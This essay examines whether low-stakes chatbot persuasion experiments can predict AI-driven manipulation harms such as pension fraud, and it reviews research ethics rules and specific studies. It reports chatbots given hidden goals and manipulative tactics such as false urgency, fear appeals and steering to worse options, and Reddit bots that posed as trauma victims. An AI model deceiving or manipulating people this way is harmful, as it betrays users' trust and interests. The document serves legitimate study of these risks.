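# Extrapolating from low-stakes persuasion experiments to high-stakes manipulation risk

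## The task: judging harmful influence from harmless experiments

Persuasion research measures how far a message, an advert or a conversation changes what people believe or do. Many researchers now study AI systems, chiefly chatbots built on large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce fluent replies). They randomly assign people to a chatbot conversation or a control group, then compare the two groups' opinions or choices. The choices are nearly always harmless, because researchers may not hurt people to find out whether a chatbot could persuade them to make a harmful choice. But developers and regulators use the results to judge the risk of harms such as savings lost to fraud or dangerous decisions about health.

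Two cases show how far the experiments are from the harm they are used to judge. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) of Google DeepMind, a participant discusses a public policy with a chatbot and then gives part of a $3 bonus to a non-profit that turns out not to exist. In the second case, which is hypothetical, a saver talks with a chatbot for some weeks and then moves her pension into a fraudulent fund. CBS News reported a similar real case in *AI is fueling a massive surge in crypto fraud schemes*. Kyle Holder, a 73-year-old former occupational therapist, sent fraudsters almost $300,000 from her retirement and savings accounts in under three months, after a friendly stranger calling herself Niamh wrote to her on WhatsApp. An investigator thinks the fraudsters probably used AI tools to write their scripts, though nobody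 has shown that Niamh was a chatbot.

How much can we learn about the saver's decision from the participant's? The participant has far less money at stake. The bonus in the British version of the DeepMind study was £3, while British victims of pension scams lost £47,000 on average in 2025, according to Action Fraud figures in Which?'s *The warning signs of a pension scam*. The two decisions also differ in other ways, some of which matter more than the sums.

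### Terms

To illustrate the basic terms, suppose a bank invites 1,000 customers to move money into a new savings account. Half of them, chosen at random, first talk with a chatbot that recommends the account. In the chatbot group, 100 of the 500 customers move their money, compared with 50 of the 500 in the other group.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Any communication meant to change what a person believes or does | The chatbot explains the interest rate and recommends the account |
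| Manipulation | Persuasion that works by deceiving people or getting round their reasoning | The chatbot pretends that the offer closes tonight |
| Baseline rate | The share of people who would make the choice without the influence attempt | 50 in 500, or 10% |
| Influence effect | The difference that the attempt makes to that share, compared with a control group | 20% instead of 10% |
| Percentage points | The unit for the plain difference between two percentages | From 10% to 20% is a rise of 10 percentage points, although the share has doubled |
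| Odds ratio | The odds of the choice in the treated group divided by the odds in the control group | 0.25 ÷ 0.11, or 2.25 |
| External validity | How far a result holds for other people, settings, treatments and outcomes | Whether the chatbot would do as well with pensioners, or for a fraudulent account |

Manipulation is a kind of persuasion, so counting changed choices does not distinguish manipulation from other persuasion. A customer who moved her money may have liked the interest rate or believed a false deadline, and the data would look the same either way.

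The odds ratio needs more care, because many studies report little else. Odds are the share of people who do something divided by the share who do not. In the bank's case, the odds were 0.10 ÷ 0.90 in the control group and 0.20 ÷ 0.80 in the treated group, which gives an odds ratio of 2.25 and one extra customer in every ten. Suppose a chatbot had the same odds ratio for an act that only one person in 1,000 would otherwise commit. The share would rise from 0.1% to about 0.22%, or roughly one extra person in every 800. Most seriously harmful acts have low baseline rates, so an odds ratio from a study of donations is not enough to estimate the number of victims without the baseline rate for the harmful act. Even with that rate, the estimate assumes that the odds ratio is the same for both kinds of act.

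### What stakes consist of

Stakes are what the decision-maker or someone else stands to lose. The word covers at least five things: the size of the loss, whether anyone can reverse it, who bears it, how wrong the act is, and whether the choice is real or imagined.

Whether a loss can be reversed deserves as much attention as its size. Associated Press and FRONTLINE reporters interviewed 58 Americans who had lost money to online scams, and only one had got any of it back, through a settlement with her bank (*'What a fool I was'*, Fortune, 2026). A widower named Simon lost $800,000 and still had to repay $185,000 he had borrowed and pay tens of thousands of dollars in tax on the withdrawals. A participant in an experiment who regrets giving away a bonus has lost only a few dollars, and in some studies the researchers undo the choice afterwards.

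How wrong an act is and how much money it takes are separate things. Giving £50 to a malaria charity costs the same as paying £50 for a stranger's stolen medical records, but a person might resist buying the records for reasons unrelated to money, and those reasons would not arise in a study of donations. It also matters who bears the loss, because people may be less careful with other people's losses than with their own, or more careful.

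A study can be high on one of these and low on the rest, so its subject matter is a poor guide to its stakes. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, recruited 400 South Korean employees who bear the investment risk of their workplace pensions. The participants divided a pension balance among eleven products, saw either an aggressive or a conservative AI-generated recommendation, and could then revise their choices. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations showed up in their final portfolios. Few household decisions matter more than how to invest a pension, but the balance in this study was hypothetical and only a performance bonus depended on the outcome.

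A drone-strike simulation was higher on wrongness and further from reality. According to UC Merced's *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI*, participants first looked at pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a strike. They then made targeting decisions with unreliable advice from a robot. Their accuracy fell from about 70% on their first choices to about 50% on their final ones. Interviews suggest that they took the task seriously, although they knew that no one could die.

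In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, and the researchers would carry out the winner's decision. The choice involved real money, but the worst possible outcome was that the winner kept less of a windfall or the charity received less.

All three are low-stakes experiments, meaning that the worst outcome of any choice is trivial, hypothetical or undone afterwards. Their stakes are low in different ways, and labeling the pension study or the drone study only as "high-stakes domain" would hide that.

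### Three inferences that people run together

Using a low-stakes experiment to predict whether manipulation could lead someone to lose their savings may involve up to three inferences: from imagined choices to real ones, from attitudes to actions, and from harmless actions to harmful ones. Any of these can fail even if the others hold.

The choices in Choi and colleagues' pension task were imagined. With their own pensions, participants might follow the same advice less closely, or more closely because the responsibility frightened them. To find out, researchers would have to offer the same choice to some people for real and to others as an exercise. An incentive-compatible task, in which participants believe that their choices have real consequences for them, usually in money, partly addresses this problem. The bonus in the pension study gave people a reason to care about risk and return,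 but their own pensions were not at stake.

The step from attitudes to behaviour has better evidence, which gives reason to doubt that survey results predict what people will do. Attitude outcomes measure what people say they think or prefer, while behaviour outcomes measure what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots urge British adults to sign real petitions. Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a control group that chatted about something neutral. But across 15 versions of the chatbot, the effect on opinions was almost uncorrelated with the effect on signing (a correlation of 0.05). In the second experiment, instructing the chatbot to argue using facts about the issue had the largest effect on opinions and the smallest on signing, though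 it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

The experiment compared only 15 versions, so a standard calculation puts the true correlation anywhere between about −0.5 and +0.5. There may be a moderate link that the experiment was too small to find. But the result means a reader can't assume the link is close enough for a shift in opinion to predict behaviour.

Maier and colleagues also found a gap between opinion and action. Participants judged the chatbot's advice much more convincing than a human adviser's, by about 0.9 standard deviations. Average donations were £25.80 after talking with the chatbot, £28.30 after talking with a person and £30.40 with no advice, but these differences could be due to chance. A persuader with a goal might have had more effect, so the result doesn't prove that chatbots can't influence donations. The researchers asked the chatbot to advise, without telling it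 to push in either direction, and when chatbots and humans suggested a sum, they suggested nearly the same one, about £36.

Even when an experiment offers a real choice and measures behaviour, its findings about harmless acts must still be extrapolated to harmful ones. The closest imitation of a fraud so far is in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025). For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners they believed were human, though one was a chatbot. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install an app. The chatbot persuaded 46% of them and the human 18%. The request imitated the point in a scam when the fraudster gets a victim to install a fake investment platform, but the app was benign, agreeing took a minute or two, and the sample was very small.

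Other researchers note the same limit in their own studies. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes its behaviour outcome, a £1 donation, as "consequential but low-stakes". Hackenburg and colleagues call petition-signing and small donations "relatively low-cost". *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) studies people shopping for eBooks and leaves open whether the effects extend to electronics or financial products. Direct evidence is scarce because realistic studies with people are often "ethically infeasible" when the topic is harmful, as *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) notes. That paper measures how readily AI models attempt such persuasion, not whether it succeeds.

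It helps to check which of these inferences a study still requires. The $3 donation study measured an act, and participants believed the money was real, so the main remaining inference is from harmless to harmful. A survey about how people would invest an imaginary sum requires all three.

### Two opposed intuitions

Would a chatbot's influence effect be smaller or larger if the choice could do harm? Sensible people give opposite answers.

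On one view, larger stakes make people more careful, so experiments overstate the risk. Someone deciding about £1 has little reason to think hard or to disappoint a pleasant chatbot, while someone deciding about her pension can sleep on it, ask her daughter and look up the firm. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* concedes that its simplified shop left out the careful weighing of costs in real purchases. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that they paid people to sit through the conversation, and that such engagement may be hard to get outside a paid survey. Effects can also fade, as in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, where the effect on donations was no longer detectable at follow-up.

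The opposite view, that experiments understate the risk, starts from how real manipulators work. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from the compounds in Southeast Asia that run romance-baiting scams, in which fraudsters befriend or court a person online before steering them to a fake investment. Operators lie about who they are and write daily for weeks or months. They find out early whether a target has money and is lonely, responsive and not very sceptical, and they drop anyone who falls short. Victims see early gains and can often make a small real withdrawal before the operators press them for larger sums.

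Hardly any of this happens in an ordinary experiment. Target selection is probably the hardest part to reproduce. If one person in a hundred is highly susceptible, a random sample of 1,000 contains about ten of them, too few to change the average much. A fraudster who screens thousands of strangers spends most of his time on the highly susceptible ones.

Deceit also weakens the argument from caution, because people can only be careful about losses they see coming. Holder thought she was investing. After she made a small first transfer, thousands of dollars appeared in her digital wallet, and each later step looked less risky than it was. She did become wary, writing about two months in, "Please assure me this is not a scam," but by then she had sent money repeatedly. Suspicion doesn't always stop people, either. Fortune (2026) describes a woman named Jean who half knew that her online partner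 did not exist, had heard months of warnings from everyone around her, and knew that she would send the money anyway.

Cases like these prove that high stakes do not always protect people. They cannot show how often high stakes do protect people, because reporters interview those who paid, not the many who stopped replying. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) measured how often people followed such advice. They tracked 2,302 people in Britain, most of whom had talked with a chatbot about health, careers or relationships, and scored the advice for how consequential, reversible and time-consuming it was. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the advice. For advice with high scores, the figure was still above 60%, and the researchers found no reliable link between stakes and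 compliance.

That is weak evidence against the idea that people become much more careful as stakes rise. Participants reported their own behavior, and nearly 60% of a control group that had chatted about hobbies also said they had followed advice. The researchers did not vary the stakes, which they say would be "ethically very challenging". They also filtered out harmful advice, and following sensible advice about a serious problem does not show a lack of caution.

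Both intuitions may well be right. People may respond more cautiously to the same message when they have more to lose, while a fraudster gains an advantage by using different messages, staying in contact longer and choosing targets. The two effects need separate estimates, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

The work starts with the rules of research ethics, which determine what experiments can exist, and then turns to the AI studies and what was at stake in each. Older research can fill some of the gaps. Economists and psychologists have tested whether larger stakes weaken framing effects (changes in choice that come from wording alone) and other biases, whether people comply with requests to do harm, and what happens to effects outside the study. The next step is to examine designs that come closer to the harmful case, either by keeping a real decision and removing the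 harm or by substituting a similar decision. The final step, which depends on all the others, is to estimate the risk and state the uncertainty.

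## Establish what research ethics rules permit

Researchers often cite ethics to explain why the choices in their experiments are harmless. Akbulut and colleagues write that it is "not defensible to induce real harm" in human experiments, and cite the Belmont Report, the 1979 statement of principles behind the American rules. Those rules allow a good deal of risk, and they cover many trials of drugs that may injure the patients who take them. But researchers may hardly ever hide a serious risk from the people they expose to it, which a realistic imitation of a fraud would involve.

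### How the limits came about

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram led volunteers to believe they were giving a stranger dangerous electric shocks. The psychologist Diana Baumrind objected in 1964 that he had put people through severe distress they had never agreed to, and she doubted that a conversation afterwards could repair it. Milgram replied that the volunteers had met the unharmed stranger before they left, and that about 84% of those who answered a later questionnaire were glad to have taken part. This is some evidence against lasting harm, but it doesn't resolve the objection about consent, because people can be glad of an experience they would have refused beforehand.

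The federal rules grew out of a worse case, the Tuskegee syphilis study. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service left some 400 Black men in Alabama untreated for syphilis so it could observe the disease, and let them think its doctors were treating them. After the press exposed the study, Congress set up a national commission, which wrote the Belmont Report. The US health department then revised its regulations in response to the commission's work (HHS, 1981).

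Under the Belmont Report, researchers must respect people's own decisions about taking part, weigh risks against benefits and share the burdens of research fairly. They may withhold information from participants only if the study could not work otherwise, no undisclosed risk is more than minimal, and they have an adequate plan for telling people afterwards. The report can therefore be cited against hiding serious risks from participants, but it gives little support to the broader claim that no experiment may risk real harm.

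### What the Common Rule allows

The main American rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021). Researchers call them the Common Rule because many federal agencies share the text. HHS (2024) made no substantive changes in its latest update. The rules bind research that a federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates, though many universities apply them to all their studies. An institutional review board checks that studies comply with the rules. It has at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one from outside the institution.

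What the rules permit depends largely on whether a study poses more than minimal risk. Risk is minimal when the expected harm or discomfort is no more likely and no greater than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations. Fraudulent text messages are now part of daily life, so researchers who send people mock scams can argue that they add nothing unusual. But the size of the harm also matters, and losing a pension is not an ordinary harm, even though scam messages are common.

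Studies of "benign behavioral interventions" can skip most of the ethics review. To qualify, an intervention must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive, and unlikely to have a significant adverse lasting impact. The researchers must also have no reason to think participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. Only adults who agree in advance can take part. The regulation gives three examples: playing an online game, solving puzzles in noisy conditions, and deciding how to split "a nominal amount of received cash" with someone else. The last is very close to the donation task in many persuasion experiments, so a researcher who measures influence by small donations is following an example the government has already approved.

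*A Guidance and Educational Tool for Benign Behavioral Interventions* (2017), from the federal advisory committee SACHRP, explains that the exemption is for research in which a board's review would add little protection. Only the intervention has to be brief, not the data collection, so a researcher could ask people about their choices weeks later. A study in which a chatbot befriended participants for two months would be very unlikely to qualify. A study that used participants' bank records would not qualify either, because the exemption covers only information that people give in speech, writing or recordings.

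The exemption also limits deception. Researchers may mislead participants about the nature or purpose of the study only if the participants have agreed beforehand to being misled or kept unaware. Unlike most fraud victims, these participants know that they may be deceived.

Studies outside the exemptions go to the board. If a study poses minimal risk and is of a listed type, a single experienced reviewer can approve it, but only the full board can reject it. Other studies need approval from a majority at a board meeting. The board must find that the researchers have minimised the risks, and that the remaining risks are reasonable given any benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce.

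That test sets no fixed limit on risk. The consent rules specify what researchers must explain about compensation and medical treatment when a study poses more than minimal risk, which implies that such studies are allowed. Under strict conditions, eCFR's *Research involving greater than minimal risk and no prospect of direct benefit* allows studies involving children that will not help the child but are likely to yield knowledge about the child's disorder or condition.

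Under the Common Rule, boards should also not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings as risks of the research. If a paper on effective manipulation might teach fraudsters something, the researchers have reason to take care over publication, but the board should not weigh that possibility in its review.

The real obstacle to a realistic manipulation experiment is the rule on consent. As Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* explains to its researchers, deceptive studies leave out part of what people must normally hear before they agree, usually some or all of the study's true purpose. A board can permit this only under the following conditions:

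- The study poses no more than minimal risk.
- The researchers could not practicably do it otherwise.
- The change will not harm participants' rights or welfare.
- Participants will learn more afterwards, whenever that is appropriate.
- If the study uses identifiable information, it could not practicably do without it.

Because of the first condition, a board can approve a risky study if participants know the risk, or a deceptive study if the risk is minimal, but ordinarily not a study that is both risky and deceptive. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot could talk savers into a bad investment. She could tell them that they might lose $500 of their own money, and a board might agree if the knowledge seemed important enough. She could also deceive them about the chatbot's purpose while they invest a $3 bonus. But she could not get a waiver to put their savings at risk by deceiving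 them. The $500 study would therefore leave out the deception that made Kyle Holder's losses possible.

Ethics rules also constrain how researchers select participants. Fraudsters look for people who are lonely and responsive, whereas ethics boards must require extra safeguards for participants who are likely to be vulnerable to coercion or undue influence. Researchers may study such people, but they can't treat their vulnerability simply as a way to get a larger effect.

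### Professional codes, Canada and debriefing

The American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017) sets further duties for psychologists, whoever funds them. They may use deception only if the study's likely value justifies it and no effective alternative without deception is feasible. They may never deceive people about research that is reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as they can, no later than the end of data collection, and let participants withdraw their data. The standard on deception does not mention financial loss, though losing one's savings would surely be severely distressing.

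Canada's rules are nearly the same. Universities that take federal research money must follow the Tri-Council Policy Statement, which lets an ethics board relax the normal consent requirements only if the risk is minimal, the change is unlikely to harm participants' welfare, and the researchers could not properly answer their question otherwise. It defines minimal risk slightly differently, by comparing the study's risks with those in the parts of participants' own everyday lives that relate to the research. Under this definition, the risk of a small investment loss might be minimal for people who already trade shares online but more than minimal for people who never do.

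All these rules rely on debriefing, which means telling participants afterwards what was done, what was false and why. Some evidence suggests that debriefing can reverse changes in belief. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans, in which a chatbot argued for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. Chatbots that argued for the theory raised belief substantially, and later corrections reversed the increase. Actions are harder to reverse, because researchers can return a bonus but can't recover money that a participant has sent elsewhere. Researchers also can't debrief someone who has stopped answering.

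### Facebook and review inside companies

A company that pays for its own research usually falls outside the Common Rule. For one week in January 2012, for example, Facebook altered the news feeds of about 689,000 users without telling them about the experiment. It showed some of them fewer posts with positive words and others fewer posts with negative words. Users who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word per thousand words they wrote.

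The results caused an outcry when they appeared in a scientific journal in 2014. The paper treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Cornell University, where one of the researchers worked, had not put the experiment through its review board, on the grounds that Facebook had run it independently. The journal then published a statement of concern about consent, which acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule. According to Swissinfo, Facebook defended the experiment as an important test of how its feed affected people's emotions, but later admitted that it had gone about it the wrong way.

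Independent academics chair Google DeepMind's internal Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee, which supervised the study by Akbulut and colleagues. The researchers invented investment funds and food supplements as well as the non-profits. The study ended with a debriefing video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz for every participant. A committee like this may be at least as strict as a university's. But a company that sets up a committee voluntarily is free to change its remit, whereas a university that seriously breaches the Common Rule can lose federal research money.

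### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

r/ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum with almost four million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies there. Their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), covers 1,061 posts, which they randomly assigned to three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the text of the post. Personalised replies also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another AI model guessed from the person's posting history. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.

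| Type of reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic AI | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI trained on past successes | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human comments | 3% | 2–3% |

The gap between AI and human replies is large, but the researchers did not randomly assign posts to receive AI or human replies. Their software wrote 16 drafts of each reply and posted the best, while the human figure includes every direct reply. They also excluded more than half of the posts from the analysis because the posts had later disappeared from the forum. The comparison between personalised and generic replies was randomised, and it gives no good evidence that personal information helped.

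People also lose nothing by giving a delta. The researchers deceived people far more than most experimenters do, but the posters had no more to lose by changing their minds than someone taking a paid survey. The danger came from what the accounts told them, which shows that an experiment can put people at risk even when the choice it studies is trivial. The forum's moderators, CMV Mod Team (2025), told members in *META* that AI accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

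The university's ethics committee reviewed the plan in April 2024, as one of four studies on reducing political polarisation. It called the study "exceptionally challenging" and wanted a better justification, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Swissinfo reports that it also advised the researchers to tell participants as much as possible and to follow all the platform's rules. The advice was not legally binding, and the researchers then broke the forum's ban on undisclosed AI. The moderators say the researchers also switched from values-based arguments to personalised ones without going back to the committee.

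In their defence, the researchers pointed out that people come to this forum to hear arguments against their views. They said that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. In their draft, they also gave a scientific reason, which was that paid participants who know someone is observing them may not behave as people do in ordinary life. The university likewise called the insights important and the risks minimal when it declined to oppose publication.

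Critics disputed nearly all of this. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), said that manipulating people by deception and without consent could not be low-risk. Sara Gilbert of Cornell argued that the experiment harmed the whole forum, because members might no longer trust that they were talking to people. The moderators added that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts without experimenting on anyone there.

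That last objection is only partly convincing. Researchers can't tell from a downloaded copy whether the person who wrote a post would have changed their mind, but there were ways to study covert persuasion without putting fake people in a public forum. For example, Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 participants to different chatbots, one of which quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up.

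In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, described how a Swiss committee might judge such a case. She would ask whether the risks were only those of daily life, whether any other method could answer the question, and whether the knowledge was worth the loss of consent. Researchers would then have to inform participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. She would also have required the moderators' permission, just as researchers ask a school before studying its pupils. She thought the fake trauma therapist probably meant the study was no longer low-risk, though she admitted she might not have foreseen it.

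Hurst's tests resemble the American conditions for waiving consent, and the Zurich study would have had difficulty meeting either. The researchers have a serious argument for using a natural setting, but it doesn't explain why the accounts needed invented traumas or why nobody asked the moderators for permission. The moderators say they would have refused, but that isn't a good reason for not asking.

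The lead researcher received a formal warning. The committee promised stricter review, including coordination with online communities before experiments begin. Reddit banned the accounts and began making legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers*.

### Why most studies stay harmless

The written rules permit higher-stakes studies than researchers usually attempt. A study with a small donation and a short conversation may qualify for an exemption, but one in which participants could lose $500 needs a full board meeting and a strong argument. Researchers with limited time therefore have a reason to choose the donation study.

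Boards also have reasons to be cautious. In 2013 SACHRP reported that boards struggled to determine whether and how the criteria for a full waiver of consent applied. A board is also more likely to face public criticism for approving a harmful study than for blocking a useful one. Even if an ethics committee approves an experiment, Reddit and its moderators can forbid it, and other platforms may be quicker to do the same after the Zurich affair.

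High-stakes experiments are scarce partly because of cost and caution, and a researcher who wants to raise the stakes should ask which feature of the design is the problem. Larger sums are easier to justify when the researchers supply the money, because participants can then lose only what the study gave them. The budget may limit the sums before an ethics board does, although boards do check that a payment is not so large that people feel unable to refuse.

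The table shows how the Common Rule treats five features that matter for manipulation research. A study with several of these features needs the strictest review that any one of them requires.

| Feature | When a benign study may be exempt | When it needs more review |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Participants agree in advance to being misled or kept unaware | Without that agreement, a board must approve the change to consent, and can do so only at minimal risk |
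| Real money | Participants divide a nominal sum that the researchers provide | Participants could lose their own money; a loss beyond minimal risk normally requires a full board meeting and open disclosure |
| Vulnerable people | They are adults who can agree for themselves, and the study does not target prisoners | Boards must add safeguards for people open to undue influence; children and prisoners have separate rules |
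| Illegal acts | The study only asks about them, and answers are anonymous or could not harm participants if disclosed | Identifiable answers that could lead to prosecution need at least a limited privacy review; inducing a real crime would need full review and could itself be illegal |
| Lasting effects | A significant adverse lasting impact is unlikely | The board must weigh the likely harm against the value of the knowledge; if the risk is more than minimal, it cannot waive consent |

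## Record what each AI experiment put at stake

In the main experiments on AI influence so far, no participant could lose more than £4 in cash. The experiments differ less in their stakes than in whether the chatbot promoted a bad option, whether the participant's choice took effect, and what the control group did. Some results that look like evidence about stakes depend on these design features.

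### Three subjects and a small bonus

Google DeepMind's study deals with subjects in which a bad decision can do serious damage. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. They used Google's model Gemini 3 Pro. Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups:

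- The first group talked with a chatbot that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and false urgency.
- The second group's chatbot also had a hidden goal, but its instructions told it not to deceive anyone or make things up.
- The control group had no chatbot and turned over cards that favoured one side.

Afterwards participants gave their view again and faced two requests, one free and one that cost money.

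In the policy task, the free request was to sign a petition and the costly one was to donate to the invented non-profit, in steps of 10% of the bonus. Both requests matched the view the participant had just given, so nobody was asked to donate to a cause they opposed. The researchers also told participants not to leave the browser window, so that they would not look up the non-profit and find that it did not exist. People with a lot to lose can usually check such things, and the rule may have made participants easier to influence than they would be outside the experiment.

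In the finance task, participants first divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one. They then received an extra $1, which they could keep or invest in the mix they had chosen. They believed it might double, hold its value or halve, so the most they could lose was 50 cents. If doubling was as likely as halving, investing would pay off on average, so someone who invested after talking with the chatbot may have made a sensible choice.

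In the health task, participants chose between two supplements, one stronger and one less likely to cause side effects. They could give up some or all of their bonus for a trial of three to seven days. The supplements did not exist, so participants faced no risk of side effects.

In finance and health, the free request was an offer to consult an adviser about the choice. This is an odd sign of harmful influence, since people who talk to a professional before investing are usually protecting themselves.

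The percentages below come from the researchers' counts and compare the control group with the group whose chatbot had manipulative instructions. A view counts as "strengthened" if the participant moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale they already favoured. Differences of three points or fewer could be due to chance.

| Outcome | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
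| Strengthened their view | 47% → 56% | 17% → 49% | 58% → 59% |
| Changed sides | 31% → 49% | 35% → 65% | 46% → 55% |
| Agreed to the free request | 34% → 40% | 17% → 20% | 20% → 21% |
| Committed money | 12% → 15% | 52% → 62% | 10% → 11% |

The baseline rates for committing money range from 10% to 52%, even though all the sums are tiny. People had a chance to profit in the finance task, while in the other two they were asked to give money up.

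The researchers acknowledge that "there is no real-world harm" in their study. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the results, calls finance and health "high-stakes areas" but adds that the findings may not predict real-world behaviour. Finance and health are high-stakes topics, but nothing the participants could lose in the study was high-stakes.

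### Why health came out weakest

The chatbot made the most difference in finance and the least in health. The control group's results suggest that the difference in health was small because the cards alone persuaded participants about as well as the chatbot did, not because people guard their health more carefully than their money. Without the chatbot, the cards strengthened the views of 58% of participants in the health task, compared with 17% in finance. With the manipulative chatbot, the health figure was 59%, the highest of the three subjects.

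Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the cards' presentation may be responsible. The health cards looked like focus group reviews, the finance cards like analysts' opinions, and the policy cards like summaries of search results. People may have liked the reviews better.

Participants also found the chatbot less knowledgeable and more repetitive in the health task. On a five-point scale, they rated its knowledge at 3.3 when it had manipulative instructions and 2.8 when it did not, compared with at least 4.1 in the other subjects. The researchers suspect that the model's safeguards on health topics made it stick too closely to the information in its instructions. Without manipulative instructions, the chatbot strengthened the views of only 50%, a smaller share than the cards did.

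The strong cards can't explain why so few people paid for a supplement. Only 10% of the control group did, so the chatbot had plenty of room to raise the figure, but it barely did. Perhaps the chatbot was too dull to persuade people, or perhaps they were wary of the side effects. The study can't show which explanation is right, because the subject, the cards, the quality of the conversation and the product for sale all changed together. A better test would vary only how serious the side effects were.

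More manipulation also didn't reliably bring more success. In the policy experiments, 30.3% of replies from the chatbot with manipulative instructions contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics, compared with 8.8% of replies from the other chatbot. The two chatbots did about equally well on all four outcomes. Across the three subjects, the manipulative instructions made a detectable difference in three of the twelve comparisons: strengthened views in finance, and both measures of opinion in health.

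Participants were less likely to come to agree with the chatbot when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned a group of people or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are correlations, and the chatbot may have resorted to guilt when somebody was already resisting. The counts of manipulative replies are also rough, because another AI model made them. That model was about 95% accurate on clear examples but matched human judgements on only 57% of a set of harder ones. A developer therefore can't estimate how much influence a chatbot has by counting its manipulative replies.

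### Chatbots that promote a worse option

None of the DeepMind tasks had a wrong answer, since a risky fund or a strong sleep supplement suits some people. A smaller experiment, with 233 participants, included options that were worse for the participant. People considered financial decisions, such as purchases, or emotional ones, such as how to resolve a conflict. One chatbot tried only to help them, a second had a hidden incentive to steer them towards an option that was not the best for them, and a third had both a hidden incentive and a set of established psychological tactics.

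Participants then rated the options. In the financial scenarios, their odds of rating the hidden incentive above the best option were 5.24 times as high with the second chatbot as with the helpful one, and 7.96 times as high with the third. In the emotional scenarios, the odds were 5.52 and 5.71 times as high. The researchers found no clear evidence that the psychological tactics helped overall, which fits the DeepMind result.

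These are large effects, but participants had nothing to lose. The researchers describe the scenarios as hypothetical and low-stakes, and the outcome was a rating, so nobody had to buy anything or resolve a real quarrel. The number of people affected would depend on the baseline rate. An odds ratio of 5.24 would raise a share of 20% to about 57%, but a share of 2% to only about 10%.

These figures and the DeepMind odds ratio of 1.52 for investing the extra dollar don't show that real money protects people, because the two experiments used quite different comparison groups. In the smaller experiment, the control group had a helpful chatbot, so the odds ratio reflects the full difference between good advice and bad. The DeepMind control group had already seen one-sided cards, so the odds ratio there reflects only what a chatbot added. On opinions about the two funds, the DeepMind odds ratios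 for the manipulative chatbot were 3.44 and 4.76, fairly close to those in the smaller experiment.

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better, so mistakes were easier to identify. A chatbot that promoted the better fund increased correct choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund reduced them by almost 30. The chatbot's influence was just as strong when participants believed that a bank had provided it and knew that the bank had an interest in their choice. This is more useful evidence about fraud than a shift between two reasonable funds, because personal taste can't explain the result.

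Shopping experiments measure something milder. For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2,012 regular readers of e-books each picked a book to keep from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search engine or a chatbot. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books on offer as sponsored. Five versions of the shop promoted them in different ways:

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Share who chose one |
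|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people while hiding that it was doing so | 40.7% |

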